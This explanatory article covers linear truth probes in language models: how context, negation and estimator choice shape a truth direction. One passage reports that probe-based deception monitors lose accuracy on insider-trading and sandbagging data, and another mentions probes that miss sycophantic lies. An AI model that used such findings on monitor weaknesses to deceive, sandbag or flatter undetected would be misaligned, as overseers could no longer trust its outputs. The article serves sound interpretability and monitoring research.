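# Separating what is general in a concept direction from what is specific to its context

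## What is a concept direction, and how does context affect it?

A concept direction is a direction in the space of a language model's internal states along which some concept, such as the truth of a sentence, appears to vary. Researchers find one by comparing the model's internal states on texts that have the concept with its states on texts that lack it. They then use it to detect the concept in new text or to change how the model behaves. Much of this work concerns truth, where a direction found on one kind of text often fails on another. A direction that separates true from false sentences about cities may do no better than chance on sentences that require counting, and on some sentences it may label the true ones false and the false ones true. It is hard to tell how much of a direction reflects the concept and how much reflects its context, meaning the topic, sentence form, prompt wording,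 task or dataset in which the concept appears.

### From text to a vector

Software splits text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and a language model predicts the next token from the ones before it. The model converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized model from Meta). Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a second part that works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector instead of overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum, which every layer reads from, the residual stream. After the last layer, the final token's vector determines the probabilities of the next token.

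An activation is the vector that the stream holds at one token after one layer. It has hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones; in the 8-billion-parameter Llama models it has 4,096. Elhage and colleagues also point out that the stream has no privileged axes. Rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's output. So there is no reason to expect any single number in an activation to mean something by itself, and it makes more sense to look for concepts along directions, which combine all the numbers.

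The usual tool for this is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced as a way to study what the intermediate layers of a neural network contribute. A probe has one weight for each number in the activation. Its score for an activation x is

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

where d is the length of the vector. Geometrically, the score measures how far x lies along the direction w. Training picks a w that gives high scores to positive examples and low scores to negative ones. When the labels are true and false, researchers call w a truth direction. Probes commonly subtract the mean activation of the training set from x beforehand, so that zero becomes the natural dividing line.

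AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. A value of 1 means the scores separate the two classes perfectly, and 0.5 means they do no better than chance. A value of 0 also means perfect separation, but with every false statement scoring above every true one. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so adding the same constant to every score leaves it unchanged. The same shift can make accuracy, the share of statements on the correct side of a fixed threshold, fall sharply.

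Researchers compare two directions without test data by using cosine similarity, (w·v) / (|w||v|), where |w| is the length of w. It is 1 for directions that coincide, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.4 is much higher than chance would produce, even though the directions still differ substantially. Plain cosine similarity is an imperfect guide to whether a probe will work in other contexts, because activations vary much more along some directions than others.

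### The standard experiment

Most studies of truth directions follow a method that Marks and Tegmark (2023) laid out in *The Geometry of Truth*, using Meta's LLaMA-2 models. They assembled sets of short declarative sentences, each set with a fixed template and topic, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'", and "x is larger than y". About half of the sentences in each set are true. They kept the statements simple and uncontroversial because they wanted to know how a model represents truth, not how many facts it has stored. Truth here means the factual correctness of a statement, and does not cover answers to questions, insincere opinions, or obedience to an instruction to answer wrongly.

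The experimenter runs the statements through the model one at a time and records the activation at the final token, usually the full stop. Attention only carries information forwards, so only that position has access to the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark also based this choice on an experiment. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended with the false claim that Chicago is in Canada and asked for a label. They then reran it repeatedly, each time replacing a single activation with the corresponding one from a prompt about Toronto, for which the claim is true. Replacements in three places pushed the model towards the label "TRUE". These were the city name, the last word and full stop of the statement, and the end of the prompt, where the answer forms. They took the last word and full stop as the likely place where the model stores information about whether the whole statement is true.

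After collecting the activations, the experimenter fits a probe on part of one dataset (80% in this case), tests it on the remainder, and then tests it on other kinds of datasets. The probe's performance on those other datasets is its transfer, which is sometimes strikingly high. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers could label Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy.

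To test whether the words alone could explain that result, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on the wording of the same number comparisons, with no access to any model. It scored 0.49 on the Spanish translations, against 0.97 for the published probes. So something in the activations carries over to the translations that the surface wording does not supply.

### An additive model of context

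Because layers write to the stream by adding, a sum is a natural first description of an activation. For a text in context k, write

x = μₖ + y(s + uₖ) + ε

Here μₖ is the average activation in that context, and y is the label, +1 for true and −1 for false. The vector s is the part of the truth direction shared by every context, and uₖ is the context-specific part, which can differ between contexts. The noise term ε covers everything about an individual sentence that is unrelated to its label. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) fitted a model of this form by least squares, with a single context-specific vector whose sign depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negated.

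With data from context k only, the mean of the true examples minus the mean of the false ones is 2(s + uₖ), plus sampling error. More data reduces the sampling error but cannot separate s from uₖ, because the two always appear as a sum.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured this for a different concept, evaluation awareness (whether a model's activations register that someone is testing it). He wrapped identical task text in 36 combinations of wording and computed a direction from each, in ten small open models. Two directions from the same wording but separate halves of the items had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for two directions from different wordings. Of the variance in the directions, 27.3% was common to all wordings, and nearly all the rest was specific to either the text that announced a test or the text that suggested ordinary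 use. The paper is a single-author preprint, and the exact split depends on which wordings he chose, but the gap in similarity is too large for a few odd phrasings to explain. A direction can therefore look extremely stable across items even when most of it comes from the prompt.

In this model, what counts as "shared" depends on which contexts are compared. With several contexts, we can define s as the average of their directions and each uₖ as the departure from that average, but a new context may then reveal that some of s was never general. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge a version of this problem, since their probes cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" on simple, uncontroversial statements.

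Context can interfere with a probe in three ways.

Context can shift the mean activation. Changing the topic or the sentence form moves the activations of true and false statements alike, and these shifts are large compared with the truth signal. Bürger and colleagues found that the two main truth-related directions accounted for only about 10% of the variance in raw activations, but more than 60% after they subtracted each topic's mean and averaged within each class. A shift adds the same amount to every score in the new context, so the AUROC within that context stays the same, but a threshold set in the old context no longer fits. Subtracting the new context's mean corrects this if the sample used to estimate it has roughly equal numbers of true and false statements.

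A context can also add a feature that tracks the label only in that context. After Bürger and colleagues removed their two truth directions from activations of statements about cities, a probe could still separate the true statements from the false ones, but the direction it used failed on other topics. They think individual topics have their own features that happen to correlate with truth. Relying on such a feature makes a probe more accurate on that topic but adds noise when the probe is used on others.

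A feature does the most damage when its relation to the label reverses. Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements separate in opposite directions for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", whereas in the 70B model they separate in the same direction. The transfer scores that *How High Is 0.6?* collects are consistent with this. A probe trained on the "larger" sentences scores 0.07 on the "smaller" ones in the 13B model and 0.55 in the 70B model. The wording-only classifier scores 0.00, presumably because putting a big number first makes a "larger" sentence true and a "smaller" sentence false.

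In a made-up two-dimensional example, the shared component is s = (1, 0), the training context's own component is u = (0, 2), and each dimension has independent noise with standard deviation 1. The difference of means then points along (1, 2). The table compares its AUROC with that of the shared direction, (1, 0), in three contexts.

| Direction | Training context | Context where u is absent | Context where u is reversed |
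|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), from the training data | 0.999 | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| (1, 0), shared component only | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The direction (1, 2) performs better than the other direction in the training context, but worse outside it. Choosing between them by training performance would always select (1, 2), which would be the right choice if the probe were used only in that context.

### Why the test has to leave the training context

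Probes are usually applied to text unlike the text they were trained on. One use for a truth direction is monitoring, which means computing the score while a model runs to flag outputs that its own activations mark as false. The operator has labels for texts written or staged for the purpose, and wants to catch lies in unlabelled conversations. The other use is steering, which means adding the direction to the activations to change the model's outputs. Steering also requires the direction to work on text unlike its source, and a direction that classifies well everywhere may still steer poorly.

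In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) show that a monitor can perform worse when the context changes. They trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B activations from role-played deception, then applied it to two insider-trading datasets and one dataset of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The AUROCs were 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606. Probes that they trained on each target dataset, using only the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most, reached between 0.87 and 0.95. The activations therefore contained linearly readable information about deception, but the role-play data had produced the wrong direction for reading it.

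Testing on held-out examples from the training dataset cannot detect this, because in the additive model those examples have the same μₖ and uₖ as the training examples, so whatever the probe takes from uₖ still helps. *Probing the Probes* (2025) distinguishes two ways a probe can fail. If the concept is missing from the activations, or present only in a non-linear form, accuracy is low and the experimenter notices. But a probe that has learned a correlate of the concept has high accuracy, so the experimenter sees no sign of a problem.

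Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) give a clear example in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, the probes classified held-out sentences of the same form almost perfectly, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated versions was about 0.

Testing whether a direction is general therefore requires holding out whole contexts, not just examples. Bürger and colleagues did this by topic. They learned their directions from all topics but one, tested them on the remaining topic, and repeated this for each topic. Their general direction had an AUROC close to 1 on the unseen topics. This is evidence that the direction works on new topics, but not that it would still work if features shared by the training and held-out data changed, such as the affirmative and negated sentence forms.

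What researchers hold out when testing a direction matters as much as whether they hold anything out. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of true and false statement (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) transferred well to the other four. Those results alone would have been good evidence for a general truth direction, but the same probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model gives up its own answer to agree with the user.

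A context also stops being held out once it has influenced any choice, such as which layer to use or which features to keep. In one search, Yoo and Skapars used labelled target examples to select a probe's features, while its weights still came from the role-play data. This raised the AUROC by more than 0.2 on the two harder datasets, and they report the result as an upper bound on transfer rather than an estimate.

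## Why do truth probes trained on plain statements fail on negated ones?

A probe trained on affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" often fails on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in France". This is probably because the true statements in affirmative training data are also the ones that mention things that belong together, so the probe can learn a mixture of the two properties. Adding "not" makes a statement false when the things it mentions belong together, and a probe that learned this mixture sometimes ranks false negated statements above true ones.

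### The 2023 finding

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a classifier to label statements true or false from a language model's activations. They used 6,084 statements on six topics, including animals, companies and chemical elements. The classifier was a small neural network, not a linear probe. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), it had layers of 256, 128 and 64 units and one output between 0 and 1. Azaria and Mitchell trained separate versions on five layers, from the middle to the last, of two 32-layer models, OPT-6.7b and Llama-2-7b. They trained each version on five topics and tested it on the sixth, and it did well on the unseen topics.

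Those topics all contained mostly affirmative sentences. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the classifier on the 60-layer LLaMA-30b, keeping the best of ten training runs for each dataset and layer. Its accuracy on the original six topics ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. They then negated statements from two of the topics, scientific facts and companies, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 0.5.

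| Test set | Layer 60 | Layer 56 | Layer 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.826 | 0.821 | 0.810 |
| Negated facts, affirmative training only | 0.408 | 0.373 | 0.373 |
| Negated facts, negated company statements added to training | 0.526 | 0.568 | 0.601 |
| Companies | 0.722 | 0.766 | 0.742 |
| Negated companies, affirmative training only | 0.555 | 0.460 | 0.431 |
| Negated companies, negated facts added to training | 0.567 | 0.629 | 0.596 |

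When the probes were trained only on affirmative statements, five of the six accuracies on negated statements were below chance. In the second attempt, the training set contained the affirmative version of every test statement and negated statements on the other topic, but accuracy still never exceeded 0.63. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifier had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training sets but not in even slightly broader contexts.

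The second attempt is weaker evidence than it looks, because the training data for its test on negated facts had only 550 negated statements and about 16,000 affirmative ones. When negations make up about 3% of the data, a classifier can fit the data well while getting most of the negations wrong.

### A feature that reverses

Marks and Tegmark suggested that the misleading feature might be "close association", such as that between Beijing and China. In affirmative sentences about cities, closely associated pairs appear in true statements, but in negated sentences they appear in false ones, such as "The city of Beijing is not in China".

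The correlation between a statement's truth and its text probability also reverses under negation. Marks and Tegmark correlated the truth of each statement with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to it. The correlation was 0.85 for affirmative statements about cities and 0.95 for Spanish translations, but −0.63 and −0.89 for the negated versions. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although that makes the sentence false.

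Probes trained on plain statements may fail on negated ones because they detect how probable the text is. To test this, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on text that makes no factual claim, where the last token was either the model's most likely continuation or its hundredth most likely. These probes classified the Spanish translations accurately but did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability are opposed. A probe that detects only probability therefore fails on negations in the same way as Levinstein and Herrmann's classifier. Probes trained on affirmative and negated statements together do well on both, so the activations must also contain information about truth beyond probability. Association and probability are hard to tell apart on these sentences, and either could explain the failure.

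Suppose the activations contain one feature, f⁺, that tracks truth in both datasets, and another, f⁻, that tracks truth in the affirmative dataset and falsehood in the negated one. If f⁺ varies more, true and false statements separate in the same direction in both datasets. If f⁻ varies more, they separate in opposite directions. If both vary strongly, the two directions are roughly perpendicular. Marks and Tegmark offered this as an interpretation of their plots and did not isolate f⁻, the association feature.

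### Splitting the truth direction in two

Bürger and colleagues turned the idea into a model that they could fit. They approximated the activation a of a statement as

a = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

The label τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the polarity p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector μ is the mean activation of the statement's dataset, and each topic has separate datasets for affirmative and negated statements. The general truth direction t_G contributes the same way for both polarities, while the contribution of the polarity-sensitive truth direction t_P changes sign under negation. In the additive model from the previous section, t_G is the shared component and p t_P is the context-specific one.

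The product τp is the truth value that a sentence would have without any "not". For sentences like "Paris is in France", this is the same as whether the city and the country match. That sentence has τ = 1 and p = 1, so the product is 1. "Paris is not in France" has τ = −1 and p = −1, so the product is again 1. "Paris is not in Australia" is true and negated, so the product is −1. The direction t_P therefore behaves as Marks and Tegmark's association feature should.

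Among affirmative statements, true ones lie on average at μ + (t_G + t_P) and false ones at μ − (t_G + t_P). A probe trained on them by difference of means finds the affirmative truth direction,

t_A = t_G + t_P

The same calculation for negated statements gives t_N = t_G − t_P. Finding how much of either direction is general requires both datasets. The sum t_A + t_N is 2t_G, and the difference t_A − t_N is 2t_P.

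Bürger and colleagues estimated both vectors at once by least squares, choosing the t_G and t_P that minimise the total squared distance between the real activations and the model's approximations. Write ã for an activation minus its dataset's mean. Setting the derivatives to zero gives two equations:

Σ τ ã = n t_G + (Σ p) t_P

Σ τ p ã = (Σ p) t_G + n t_P

With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, Σ p is zero and the equations for t_G and t_P can be solved separately, so t_G is the average of τã and t_P is the average of τpã. The general direction, t_G, is half the ordinary difference of means over the pooled, centred data. The gain comes from balancing and centring the training data, since the arithmetic is the same as for a single dataset.

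An example with made-up numbers shows the reversal when t_G and t_P are perpendicular and the polarity-sensitive part is twice as long as the general part. Each type of statement has a typical position given by two coordinates, the first along t_G and the second along t_P.

| Statement type | Position | Score along (1, 2) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True affirmative | (1, 2) | +5 | +1 |
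| False affirmative | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| True negated | (1, −2) | −3 | +1 |
| False negated | (−1, 2) | +3 | −1 |

A difference-of-means probe trained on the two affirmative types points along (1, 2). It separates them by a wide margin, but it scores true negated statements −3 and false ones +3, so it labels every negated statement wrongly. Over all four types, the mean of the true statements is (1, 0) and the mean of the false ones is (−1, 0). A probe trained on all four types points along the difference between these means, (2, 0), which is the direction of t_G, and it labels every statement correctly. Its margin on affirmative statements is smaller because it does not use t_P.

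The example also shows why a few negations in the training set may not be enough. If a share q of the statements is negated, and each group is centred and balanced between true and false, the difference of means points along t_G + (1 − 2q)t_P, which is (1, 2 − 4q) in the example. True negated statements score above zero on this direction only when q is greater than 3/8. At Levinstein and Herrmann's 3%, the direction would be about (1, 1.9), almost the same as the (1, 2) found with no negations. Their classifier was a neural network and could in principle have learned a separate rule for negated sentences, but it had only 550 examples from one topic to learn that rule from.

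Bürger and colleagues tested the two directions on held-out topics at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B. Along t_P, the AUROC was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, as expected for a direction that reverses under negation. Along t_G, it was close to 1 for both.

They also used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to test whether two directions are enough. They applied it to the activations after the centring and averaging described in the previous section. For affirmative statements alone, the first component accounted for about 60% of the remaining variance. With negated statements included, a second component became important, and the two together accounted for more than 60%, as reported in that section. The first component had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with t_G and the second 0.97 with t_P, so principal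 component analysis recovered almost the same two directions without access to polarity labels.

Adding German translations and logical compounds did not produce a third component of comparable size. Up to 40% of the truth-related variance lies outside the two directions, some of it presumably in the topic-specific features described in the previous section. Bürger and colleagues claim only that the truth subspace is at least two-dimensional, and acknowledge that other kinds of statement could reveal more structure.

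### Building a classifier from the two directions

Bürger and colleagues then built a classifier called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction). They trained it in four steps, using equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements from each topic.

1. Estimate t_G by the least-squares method above.
2. Train a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to separate affirmative statements from negated ones. Its weights form a polarity direction **p**.
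3. Reduce every training activation to two numbers, its projections onto t_G and onto **p**.
4. Train a second logistic regression on those pairs of numbers to predict whether the statement is true.

The polarity direction **p** differs from t_P: a statement's position along **p** depends only on whether it is negated, while its position along t_P depends on both truth and negation. TTPD needs **p** because affirmative and negated statements need slightly different thresholds along t_G. Suppose that affirmative statements score +1 when true and −1 when false, but negated ones score +3 and +1. True statements score higher than false ones within each group, but no single threshold works for both groups. The classifier can use **p** to identify the negated statements and subtract 2 from their scores.

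This repair does not always carry over to a new topic. When Bürger and colleagues held out the statements about cities, TTPD labelled about 200 false statements as true and made no other errors. The direction t_G still separated the true and false statements perfectly, so the errors came from a threshold that did not transfer.

TTPD also discards the truth information in t_P. A linear classifier cannot use this information for both affirmative and negated statements, because a high t_P coordinate is evidence that an affirmative statement is true but that a negated one is false. Using it for both would require multiplying the t_P coordinate by the statement's polarity, which is a non-linear operation. Bürger and colleagues suggest that a classifier that does this might be more accurate, and they expected a large gain in Gemma-7B. On unseen topics, TTPD was about as accurate as ordinary logistic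 regression trained on the same balanced data (94% against 95%), which suggests that most of the improvement on negations comes from including them in the training set.

### Is the polarity problem a fixed property of language models?

The length of t_P relative to t_G determines how badly an affirmative probe fails. In the two-direction model, the dot product of the affirmative and negated truth directions is

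t_A · t_N = (t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

When t_P, the part of the truth direction that flips under negation, is longer than t_G, the general part, the truth directions for plain and negated statements are more than 90° apart. A probe along t_A, the direction for plain statements, then labels true negated statements as false and false ones as true. When t_P and t_G are equal in length, the two truth directions are perpendicular and the probe performs at chance on negated statements. When t_G is longer, the probe works on negated statements, though with a smaller margin than on the statements it was trained on.

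Marks and Tegmark saw all of these cases in one model, LLaMA-2-13B. In the early layers, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was opposite to the one for their negations. The two directions then rotated until they were perpendicular, and in later layers they aligned. Marks and Tegmark suggested that the model first computes something like association and only later a more abstract feature that tracks truth in both datasets.

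Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance t_P and t_G explain at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 and t_G about 0.1. At layer 12 each explained about 0.33, and by layer 16 t_G explained more while t_P was declining. If these shares are proportional to the squared lengths of t_P and t_G and nothing else contributes, the cosine similarity of t_A and t_N is about −0.6 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12. The negative value at layer 7 fits the reversed probe scores on negations that the previous section reported for layers 4 to 10. The same kind of probe began to classify negations well in the middle layers.

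Layer 12 is also the layer that Bürger and colleagues used, and Poulis and colleagues argue that the two-dimensional picture captures a transition in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions. The way Bürger and colleagues chose the layer gives this some support. They took the layer where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each class. Within a single dataset, t_P separates true from false just as t_G does, so this criterion favours layers where both are strong. They found similar pairs of directions in other models, including LLaMA2-13B and Mistral-7B, but chose those layers by the same rule. Both directions are still present at layer 12, and anyone who trains a probe there has to account for them, but the layer-by-layer results show that their relative strength changes elsewhere in the model. Poulis and colleagues tested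 only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, so t_P could fade at a quite different depth in larger ones.

Model capability also seems to matter. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about each of six topics and tested them on negated statements about the same topic. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

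| Model | Topics with successful transfer to negations |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

From Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards, the type of probe made almost no difference. Bao and colleagues took this as a reply to Levinstein and Herrmann, arguing that the inconsistency is in the weaker language models and that simple probes are good enough when the model represents truth consistently. They left TTPD out of their main comparison partly because they expected t_A and t_G to converge as models improve. In the two-direction model, this happens when t_P shrinks relative to t_G.

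The trend is plausible, but the test counts an AUROC of 0.55 as a success, although such a probe would be almost useless. Bao and colleagues also tested each model at a single layer, chosen by the same kind of separation measure that Bürger and colleagues used. For Llama-3.1-8B that was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found t_G and t_P evenly matched, so a failure there does not mean that the probe would fail at higher layers. In Llama-2-7B, true and false statements hardly separated at the chosen layer on any topic except Spanish translations, so on most topics there may have been no clear truth signal to transfer. The models also differ in training data as well as size. Mistral-7B has about as many parameters as Llama-2-7B, but its probes transferred on four topics and barely on a fifth.

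A probe trained only on affirmative statements can fail on negated ones even when the model has a general truth direction. Bürger and colleagues found such a direction in LLaMA3-8B, and it worked on negated statements from every topic at a layer where t_A did not. The failure therefore depends on the training data as well as the model. When t_P is strong, affirmative statements are a misleading sample, and balanced data can correct for this. Bao and colleagues' experiment measures how much the unbalanced sample harms the probe in each model, not whether the model has a general direction.

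Reversals also occur without the word "not". In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements separate in opposite directions for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". Association between the two numbers does not explain this, but a feature for whether x is larger would, since it goes with truth in one dataset and with falsehood in the other. The reversal is gone in the 70B model. In the 7B model, Marks and Tegmark found that the statements clustered by surface features such as the presence of the word "eighty". In LLaMA3-8B, Bürger and colleagues found that true and false statements of both kinds separate along t_G and not along t_P. They therefore preferred t_G and t_P to a pair of affirmative and negated directions, since a comparison of numbers need not be affirmative or negated.

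Levinstein and Herrmann's results do not fit well with a t_P that fades with depth. They probed layers 52, 56 and 60 of the 60-layer LLaMA-30b, where the general direction t_G should have taken over, and still found accuracies below chance. LLaMA-30b is older than the models in the later studies, and t_G may never come to dominate in it. The choice of token could also matter. Levinstein and Herrmann used the last word of each statement instead of the full stop, and Marks and Tegmark found that activations at the last word sometimes vary mainly with the word itself, so that statements ending in "China" cluster together whether or not they are true. But Levinstein and Herrmann saw little difference between the two positions in initial runs, so the model's age is the more likely explanation. Confirming this would require testing the same probe at every layer of LLaMA-30b.

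## Which estimator finds the shared direction, difference of means or logistic regression?

On balanced data, the general truth direction t_G from the previous section is half the difference between the average true activation and the average false one. Many truth probes use logistic regression instead, which can return a quite different direction from the same activations. Roughly, the difference of means estimates what a concept adds to the activations, while logistic regression finds the direction that best predicts the concept in the training context. Truth adds the shared component to the activations, so the difference of means is the more natural estimate of it, as long as nothing else in the data is correlated with truth.

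### What each method optimises

Suppose a researcher has labelled activations from one context, with mean μ⁺ for the true statements and μ⁻ for the false ones. The difference of means is

δ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The direction δ separates the average scores of the two classes more than any other direction of the same length, but it does not depend on how widely individual statements scatter around those averages. Marks and Tegmark call a probe that uses δ a mass-mean probe.

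Linear discriminant analysis, which Fisher published in 1936, does account for the scatter. Let C be the covariance matrix within the classes, which records how strongly each pair of numbers in the activation varies together after the researcher subtracts each statement's class mean. The score w·x then has variance wᵀCw within a class, and linear discriminant analysis chooses the w that maximises

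(w·δ)² / (wᵀCw)

This is the squared gap between the classes divided by the spread within them. Setting the derivative to zero shows that Cw must be a multiple of δ, so up to scale

w = C⁻¹δ

Multiplying by C⁻¹ turns the direction away from features that vary a lot within the classes. Marks and Tegmark point out that this amounts to rescaling the space so that the noise is equally large in every direction, then taking the difference of means there.

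Logistic regression models the probability that a statement is true as 1/(1 + e^(−(w·x + b))), where b sets the threshold. With labels y = ±1, it chooses w and b to minimise the average of

log(1 + e^(−y(w·x + b)))

usually with a penalty on the length of w. A statement that already lies far on the correct side adds almost nothing to this average, so the statements near the boundary largely determine the direction. Activations contain thousands of numbers, so a few hundred statements are often perfectly separable. Without a penalty, w then grows without limit, and its direction converges to the maximum-margin separator, the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes.

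The three methods are closely related. Marks and Tegmark prove that if both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, logistic regression on unlimited data finds C⁻¹δ, the same direction as linear discriminant analysis. A heavy penalty instead keeps w so short that every statement has the same influence on it, and on balanced, centred data the solution approaches a multiple of δ. Two studies that use logistic regression with different penalties may therefore be using rather different estimators.

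### Why the best reader is not the truth direction

A made-up example with two-number activations shows how the two methods can find different directions. A true statement adds (1, 0) to the activation and a false one subtracts it. A second feature adds or subtracts 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4), equally often for true and false statements. This second feature is a nuisance, meaning that it varies independently of the label. Marks and Tegmark use a similar example to argue that logistic regression can miss the truth direction even when the data contain no confound.

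| Statement | Nuisance | Activation | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (0.8, −0.6) | Score along (0.8, −0.6) after the nuisance turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | + | (2.8, 2.4) | +2.8 | +0.8 | +3.68 |
| True | − | (−0.8, −2.4) | −0.8 | +0.8 | −2.08 |
| False | + | (0.8, 2.4) | +0.8 | −0.8 | +2.08 |
| False | − | (−2.8, −2.4) | −2.8 | −0.8 | −3.68 |

The nuisance averages out within each class, so the true statements have mean (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0). The difference of means is (2, 0), which points exactly along the truth direction. Used as a classifier, it labels half of the statements wrongly, because the nuisance moves the score by 1.8 and truth moves it by only 1.

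The direction (0.8, −0.6) is perpendicular to the nuisance, so the nuisance doesn't affect the score and each of the four types falls on the correct side of the boundary. This direction is the maximum-margin separator, and logistic regression without a penalty converges to it. Linear discriminant analysis also approaches it, but needs a little extra noise in every direction, because otherwise C has no inverse.

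But this perfect reader is a mixture:

(0.8, −0.6) = 1.25 × (1, 0) − 0.75 × (0.6, 0.8)

Steering with it adds 1.25 units of truth and removes 0.75 units of the nuisance, which might be, for example, the text's formality or language.

The separator also works only if the nuisance direction stays the same. If the nuisance lies along (0.6, −0.8) in a second context, the old separator gets half of the statements wrong (last column of the table). The nuisance now contributes 3.6 times as much to its score as truth does (2.88 against 0.8), compared with 1.8 times along (1, 0). Neither the old separator nor (1, 0) classifies this context well, but the difference of means computed there would again be (1, 0). A separator trained there would be (0.8, 0.6), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.28 with the first separator, although truth has the same direction in both contexts.

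### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists who decode brain recordings have the same problem, and they separate two kinds of vector. A filter is the set of weights that extracts a signal from the data, and a pattern is what the signal contributes to the data. The distinction comes from Haufe and colleagues (2014), who call the corresponding models backward and forward. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* uses their formula to turn the weights w of a linear classifier into a pattern a:

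a = Cov(x) w

Here Cov(x) is the covariance matrix of the activations from both classes together. Each entry of a is the covariance between one number in the activation and the classifier's score. In the example, the separator's score is 0.8 for true statements and −0.8 for false ones, regardless of the nuisance value. The first number in the activation covaries with this score and the second does not, so a = (0.8, 0), which points along the truth direction even though the filter does not.

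For linear discriminant analysis, the pattern is always the difference of means. With equal numbers of true and false statements, Cov(x) = C + ¼δδᵀ, and therefore

Cov(x) C⁻¹δ = δ + ¼δ(δᵀC⁻¹δ) = (1 + ¼δᵀC⁻¹δ) δ

The factor in brackets is positive, so the result points along δ. Logistic regression should give nearly the same pattern when its weights are close to C⁻¹δ.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested this on real activations with 150 probes, covering 25 tasks at three layers in each of two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes separated activations by whether the model was on course to solve a task, rather than by truth. The pattern and the difference of means had a median cosine similarity of 0.99 in both models. The weight vector and the pattern had a median cosine similarity of 0.30 in LLaMA and 0.23 in Qwen.

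The weights were also less stable than the pattern or the difference of means. Each probe had five versions, trained on overlapping subsets of the questions. The median cosine between the two least similar versions was 0.82 to 0.84 for the weights and 0.99 for the pattern and the difference of means. The choice of questions therefore affected the weights but hardly changed the direction along which the two classes differ. A cosine of 0.82 is still high, and the instability alone would not make a probe fail.

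### When the nuisance goes with the label

The difference of means recovers (1, 0) in the example only because the nuisance is independent of truth. Suppose instead that it has the same sign as truth in three statements out of four. The true statements then have mean

0.75 × (2.8, 2.4) + 0.25 × (−0.8, −2.4) = (1.9, 1.2)

and the false ones have the opposite mean. The difference of means now points along (1.9, 1.2), which is one unit of truth plus 1.5 units of the nuisance. As a probe it labels three quarters of the training statements correctly, and it does so by following the nuisance. On data where the nuisance is independent of truth, its accuracy falls to one half.

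The four types of statement are in the same places and only their frequencies have changed, so logistic regression without a penalty finds the same separator, (0.8, −0.6), and classifies everything correctly. This is an advantage of logistic regression, and a reason not to treat the difference of means as the safe option for every dataset. Converting the filter to a pattern gives (1.9, 1.2), which brings the nuisance back in.

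The advantage depends on counterexamples, in which the nuisance and truth have opposite signs. If the signs always match, the only activations left are (2.8, 2.4) and (−2.8, −2.4), and all three methods return the same direction, which mixes truth with the nuisance. The same problem arises when a probe is trained only on affirmative statements, where close association is the nuisance. Adding negated statements supplies the missing combinations. With equal numbers of all four combinations, the difference of means is again (1, 0).

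### The worst-case argument for the difference of means

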